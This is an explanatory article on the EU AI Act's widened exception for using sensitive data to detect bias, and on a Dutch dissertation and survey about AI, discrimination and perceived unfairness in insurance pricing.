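### The wider exception of July 2026

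*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, part of a package to simplify EU digital law, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. The new article's first paragraph largely repeats the old text for providers of high-risk systems. The second extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These groups must meet the same six conditions and the test of strict necessity, but the second paragraph does not require them to look for bias.

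Lawmakers explained in the recitals that deployers can also cause harmful biases, and that such biases occur in systems that are not high-risk. They mentioned tools that score applications for public permits or licences and may in effect shut certain groups out of public services. They considered detecting and correcting such biases a substantial public interest, a term from Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026.

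The change removed two of the limits that van Bekkum had identified and left most of the others in place.

| Limit under Article 10(5) | Under Article 4a |
| --- | --- |
| Only high-risk systems | Removed |
| Only providers | Removed |
| Only biases in the datasets used for development | Remains for providers of high-risk systems; the text for the others contains no such limit |
| No explanation of which biases to look for | Remains |
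| No sharing of the data with other parties | Remains |
| Separate legal ground needed under the GDPR | Remains |

Breeze could now use ethnicity data to test its app if it met the conditions. The Dutch employer that rents a Greek recruitment system could test it on its own applicants, including for biases that appear only in use. But if the employer found a bias, it could not send the sensitive data to the developer, who may be the only party able to fix the system. The employer could presumably report anonymous results. Permanent monitoring remains difficult because organisations still have to delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

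The legal ground may be the most awkward of the remaining limits. Van Bekkum preferred to rely on a legal obligation to examine datasets, but Article 4a imposes no such obligation on the organisations it added. On his analysis, a public body might rely on its public task, while a company would probably need a legitimate interest and would have to give people a chance to object. Even providers of high-risk systems may face this problem for now. According to the recitals, these providers may use the exception to prepare for their duties, but the same reform postponed those duties, for many systems until December 2027.

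The extension also has a drawback, because it lets more parties store and access sensitive data. Van Bekkum's paper had pointed out that the restriction to providers kept that number down. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a position paper by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight partners including Amnesty International, objected to the extension in June 2026, after negotiators had agreed on the text. The organisations feared that using sensitive data in AI development would become normal instead of exceptional, especially if the EU also adopted a separate proposal to relax data protection rules for AI.

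EDRi and its partners also argued that pseudonymisation offers too little protection, because advanced AI tools can easily identify the people behind the codes. This is a fair warning, but the old exception also listed pseudonymisation, and both versions require other safeguards. Their objection about supervision is stronger. Most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to systems that are not high-risk, which makes it harder for authorities to notice misuse of the data. An organisation has to record why it needed the data, but this record offers little protection if no authority asks to see it.

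## AI in insurance and the dissertation, 2021 to 2026

Van Bekkum opens his dissertation with the case of car insurers charging different prices for different house numbers. The Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond reported this practice in 2015. Sometimes a different letter after the number was enough to change the price, as with 11A and 11B. In 2022 the organisation still found such differences within a single street, where a driver could pay up to €200 a year more than a next-door neighbour of the same age and gender with the same car.

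A house number is not a protected characteristic, so non-discrimination law helps the customer only if the higher prices amount to indirect discrimination. In insurance, EU law protects only ethnicity and gender, fewer characteristics than it protects in employment.

Van Bekkum uses "unfair differentiation" for the cases that remain. Zuiderveen Borgesius introduced the notion in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe and later added that such treatment "feels unfair". The dissertation is the first to develop it for insurance. The definition is a little awkward, because people may dislike a price that an insurer can defend, or accept one that it can't. Van Bekkum interprets the notion as a question about consumers' perceptions, so he needed a survey.

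### Two trends in insurance

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius started working on AI in insurance with an online workshop in June 2021, which they organised with Hanna Schraffenberger. Their overview paper with Heskes, *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation*, appeared in *Law, Innovation and Technology* in 2025.

The paper is about underwriting, in which an insurer assesses a customer's risk. The insurer puts customers with the same characteristics in a risk pool and uses past claims to estimate how likely people in that pool are to claim and how much their claims will cost. In the paper's example, Alice drives a light car and pays a low price because light cars cause less damage in an accident. Bob also drives a light car but pays more because he is a senior, and older drivers have more accidents in the insurer's data.

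The three authors call the first trend data-intensive underwriting, in which insurers analyse more data, or new types of data, to predict claims. They could look at web searches, shopping habits in bank records or data from household devices. With machine learning, they could also find predictive characteristics nobody had thought of, and rely more on correlations they cannot explain. Insurers still set prices by group, but the groups become smaller.

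The other trend is behaviour-based insurance, in which the price depends on the customer's tracked behaviour. A device in the car may record speed, steering and hard braking, and the insurer gives careful drivers a discount. Some life insurers give a similar discount to people whose step counters show that they walk enough. Such insurers can also try to prevent damage by encouraging safer behaviour, whereas traditional insurers mostly pay for it afterwards.

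Scholars dispute whether this makes prices individual. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argue that insurers still compare each driver with patterns found in other people's data. Van Bekkum replies that drivers can change their discount by changing their behaviour. Both points seem right. A driver decides how often to brake hard, but the insurer needs data on other drivers' accidents to know how much hard braking should affect the price.

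Both trends have spread slowly in Europe. In a 2023 survey by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, insurers mostly reported using simpler and more explainable algorithms. Dutch insurers doubted the value of social media data, and tracking every customer is expensive. Italy and the United Kingdom adopted behaviour-based car insurance early, but it remains rarer in the Netherlands.

### The risks of each trend

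An insurer that searches more data for correlations will find more proxies, and some of them may put an ethnic group at a disadvantage without the insurer noticing. Apart from this risk of indirect discrimination, the authors describe four forms of unfair differentiation:

- **Little influence.** Customers pay more because of something they cannot reasonably change. Few people would move house to get cheaper car insurance.
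- **Seemingly irrelevant characteristics.** A characteristic may predict claims and still make no sense to the customer.
- **Exclusion.** The Dutch insurer Promovendum markets its products to highly educated people, because they make fewer claims according to its statistics. It does not directly refuse others.
- **Higher prices for the poor.** An insurer may charge poorer people more, on purpose or by accident.

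Behaviour-based insurance gives customers more influence, but the last two problems can return. If every car insurer tracked its customers, bad drivers might find no affordable cover. People with higher incomes may have more time for sport and so get more of the discounts for being active. Scholars also disagree on whether tracking can lead to discrimination. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has suggested that it might, for instance if men and women drive differently on average. Others answer that anyone can change how they drive.

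### The actuarial reply

Insurers can answer that prices should follow risk. The overview paper quotes Walters's classic 1981 argument that a customer's price should depend on the losses the insurer can expect from that customer. On this view, making careful people pay for others would be unfair.

In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, the mathematicians Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) study departures from this principle. They start from a "benchmark risk price" for each type of customer and examine how an insurer groups customers into price classes. If protected groups differ in risk, their shares will differ between the classes. They prove that an insurer can make the classes more alike in composition only up to a certain point before some premiums must depart from customers' risk prices.

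Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. Low-risk customers cost €300 a year and high-risk customers €500. Group A has 10 high-risk customers and group B has 20. If prices follow risk, two thirds of the people who pay €500 belong to group B. The insurer can remove this difference by charging everyone €360, but then 70 low-risk customers pay €60 too much. On average, members of group A also pay €20 more than their risk justifies, and members of group B pay €20 less.

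This is a serious objection to any demand that groups should simply pay the same, but a weaker defence of using house numbers to set prices. Hansen and colleagues take each customer's risk price as given, while a real insurer has to estimate it from whatever it knows. A careful driver at 11A therefore pays for the accidents of other people with similar addresses. Someone who wants prices to follow individual risk might prefer a car tracker to a house number. The Dutch public also preferred the tracker.

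### What Dutch people find fair

The survey appeared in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* as *Discrimination and AI in insurance*. The researchers recruited adults from a commercial online panel, and 1,102 completed the questionnaire. They removed 96 who had taken less than four minutes, six who had failed both attention checks and one who asked them to delete the data. Of the remaining 999 respondents, 52% were women, and the average age was 50. People with a mid-level education made up 52% of the sample but 37% of the population.

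Respondents read short descriptions of insurance practices, such as "The insurer determines the premium based on the postal code of the consumer." They then indicated, from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), whether the practice was fair, acceptable and logical, and whether the policyholder could influence the premium. The scores for fairness and acceptability were almost the same. The table gives the other averages, calculated from the appendices, where van Bekkum reports deviations from the neutral score of 3.

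| Basis for the premium | Fair | Can influence | Logical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving behaviour (car tracker) | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Price of the car | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Age | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Maximum speed of the car | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Postal code | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Steps per day (life insurance) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gender | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Colour of the car | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
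| Letter in the house number | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Odd house number | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Only the car tracker and the price of the car scored above neutral for fairness, and house numbers scored lowest. The chapter's text lists the car's maximum speed instead of its price, but the appendix shows that this is a mistake.

Respondents who saw more influence also tended to find the practices fairer, and perceived influence explained 54% of the variation in perceived fairness. Perceived logic explained 84%, so much that respondents may hardly have distinguished "logical" from "fair". Both calculations seem to compare respondents rather than practices, so part of the link may come from people who tend to agree, or disagree, with everything.

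The average ratings for each practice support logic better than influence as an explanation for what respondents found fair. Respondents thought people had more influence over their daily steps than over their age, yet they found it fairer to use age. The researchers suggest this may be because some people can't walk much, a step counter misses exercise such as strength training, or the 10,000-step threshold put respondents off.

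The researchers also asked about insurance for specific groups, including family doctors, lawyers, hairdressers and the unemployed. Fairness scores for all eleven groups were between 1.8 and 1.9. They barely differed between rich and poor groups, even though insurance for doctors has long existed in the Netherlands.

Three questions were about higher prices for poorer people. In the first, a burglary insurer charged more in neighbourhoods with more burglaries, so poorer people paid more on average. This practice scored 1.8. In the second, a life insurer deliberately charged more in poorer neighbourhoods, because poorer people die earlier and so pay premiums for fewer years. This scored slightly better, at 2.2. When the researchers added that people with a migration background would therefore pay more on average, the score fell to 2.0. Respondents clearly disliked all three practices, but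 it is hard to conclude that they mind an accidental effect more than a deliberate one, because the insurance products also differed.

Van Bekkum and his co-authors call the survey a first attempt. The sample was not fully representative, and they did not ask respondents why they found something unfair. Most of the car insurance examples did not include an insurer's explanation, which might have changed some answers. They also warn of a possible "fairness paradox", in which people may reject step-counter insurance in a survey but still buy it because it is cheaper.

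Another limitation is that the survey measured opinions about data more than about AI. The introduction to the car insurance questions mentioned predictions but not AI, and insurers have long used characteristics such as age. This focus on data fits the overview paper, though, where the authors argue that many of the threats come from decisions based on large datasets rather than from machine learning in particular.

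The authors think policymakers should give surveys some attention, as long as they check the surveys' quality. But they do not want lawmakers to ban everything that people dislike, and they note that many people dislike paying taxes too.

### The dissertation and its answer

Van Bekkum defended his dissertation, subtitled *Discrimination and Unfair Differentiation in Insurance*, in the university's Aula on 11 May 2026. The manuscript committee consisted of W.H. van Boom, J.G.J. Rinkes of the Open Universiteit, J.V.J. van Hoboken of the University of Amsterdam, A.B. Terlouw and Hildebrandt, whose work he also discusses.

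His central question was to what extent insurers introduce "discrimination-related risks" by using AI for underwriting. The term covers both illegal discrimination and unfair differentiation. He concluded that insurers are likely to create new threats to fairness and non-discrimination, but could perhaps prevent them if they could test their systems properly.

The ban on using sensitive data hindered such tests for ethnicity, but it doesn't for most unfair differentiation, since a house number or an income is not sensitive data. However, an insurer cannot calculate whether customers will find a characteristic irrelevant. Most technical measures of fairness compare outcomes between groups, so they may reveal that poor people pay more, but not that using a house number seems absurd. Van Bekkum therefore suggests an independent survey. Because surveys take time and money, he suggests doing this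 once the insurer has narrowed its choice to a few characteristics.

He also argues that the test for justifying indirect discrimination protects customers more than it may seem to. As he reads it, the insurer must compare the available proxies and choose the one that harms the protected group least. In principle, it may not switch to a proxy that discriminates more. This comparison can be complicated. In a 2014 case before the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about a life insurer's use of postal codes, for example, income and health factors also played a part.

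Van Bekkum answers the central question mostly with a warning about what may happen if insurers use more machine learning. He relied on public reports and did not interview insurers, so he acknowledges that they may already use far more AI than is known. He leaves it to empirical researchers to determine whether AI is causing discrimination in insurance today.

### Why car insurance falls outside the strictest rules

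The AI Act's high-risk list includes life and health insurance but not car insurance. According to van Bekkum, Dutch insurers lobbied successfully for this limit. But the Dutch financial supervisor AFM has warned about certain uses of AI in all types of insurance, especially behaviour-based insurance.

As a result, the Act's strictest duties do not cover the house-number case that opens the dissertation. They do not require a car insurer to examine its training data for bias, and when van Bekkum defended his dissertation, a car insurer could not use the debiasing exception either. Article 4a has since opened the exception to car insurers and to insurers that rent their systems. Van Bekkum wrote that excluding insurers with rented systems affected up to a third of European insurers, but the figure in his source (about 34%) is the share of insurers' AI that comes from third parties, not the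 share of insurers that use it.

Other rules may partly fill the gap. The AI Act's ban on social scoring applies to all types of insurance. It prohibits AI systems that score people on their behaviour or personal characteristics if this leads to certain kinds of disadvantage that are unjustified or arise in an unrelated context. An insurer that based car premiums on shopping habits might have to consider whether it was breaking the ban. The dissertation leaves this question open. Van Bekkum organised a webinar on it with the insurance ethics specialist Duncan Minty on 4 September 2024, and Minty later wrote a blog post about the confusion among insurers.

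The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive, which requires insurers to review their products before selling them, might make insurers explain their choice of characteristics better. At least ten EU countries also protect people against discrimination based on socio-economic status. Van Bekkum did not study these rules in depth, so the gap he describes is mainly in the EU laws he analysed.

### Whether lawmakers should intervene

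In the Dutch summary of his dissertation, van Bekkum argues that lawmakers and regulators must develop rules specifically for insurance, but in the English abstract he only discusses whether they should. The English version matches the concluding chapter better.

In that chapter, van Bekkum gives two reasons to intervene. First, the consequences would be serious if insurers switched to machine learning, and a large technology company could speed up the switch by entering the market. Second, insurers are unsure what the AI Act requires of them, and lawmakers could clarify this.

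He gives four arguments against new rules. People found nearly every example in the survey unfair, so it is hard to know where a ban should stop. Insurers have contractual freedom, and the survey was not a referendum. The trends are also gradual, so lawmakers can wait.

If lawmakers do intervene, he thinks sector-specific rules "seem the most necessary". He thinks lawmakers should specify, or at least give guidance on, which biases are so harmful that insurers may collect sensitive data to correct them. But he writes that far more research is needed before lawmakers regulate AI in insurance.

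His caution about copying rules between sectors is convincing. An energy company may have a good reason to charge by postal code, because supplying some regions costs more, but respondents thought it illogical to price car insurance that way.

### His remarks in May 2026

Van Bekkum was less cautious in an interview that Radboud University published before his defence. He said the government lets insurers do as they please because non-life insurance is a free market. The Dutch House of Representatives had looked into protecting characteristics such as income, but he called this "merely treating the symptoms" because, he said, an algorithm will always find other characteristics to use.

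This is true of a rule that only forbids insurers to enter someone's income into a model. But if lawmakers made income a protected characteristic, the ban on indirect discrimination could also cover proxies for it. An insurer that charged more for certain house numbers, and so made poor people pay more, would have to justify its prices. The insurer might succeed, but customers would have a legal argument they lack now.

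In the same interview, van Bekkum warned that insurers are interested in large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He said these models increase the risks because they "merely predict the next word" and understand nothing about how correlations arise. His dissertation offers little support for this claim because it deals mainly with machine learning for underwriting and does not cover generative AI.

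The description was also out of date by 2026. Developers train language models to predict text, but the models can now reason through long problems, and some have produced mathematical proofs that computers have checked. But his worry about unexplained prices does not depend on that description. Even if a model reasons well, its explanation of a premium may not match how it arrived at the price, and the insurer would still have to find out which data affected the result.
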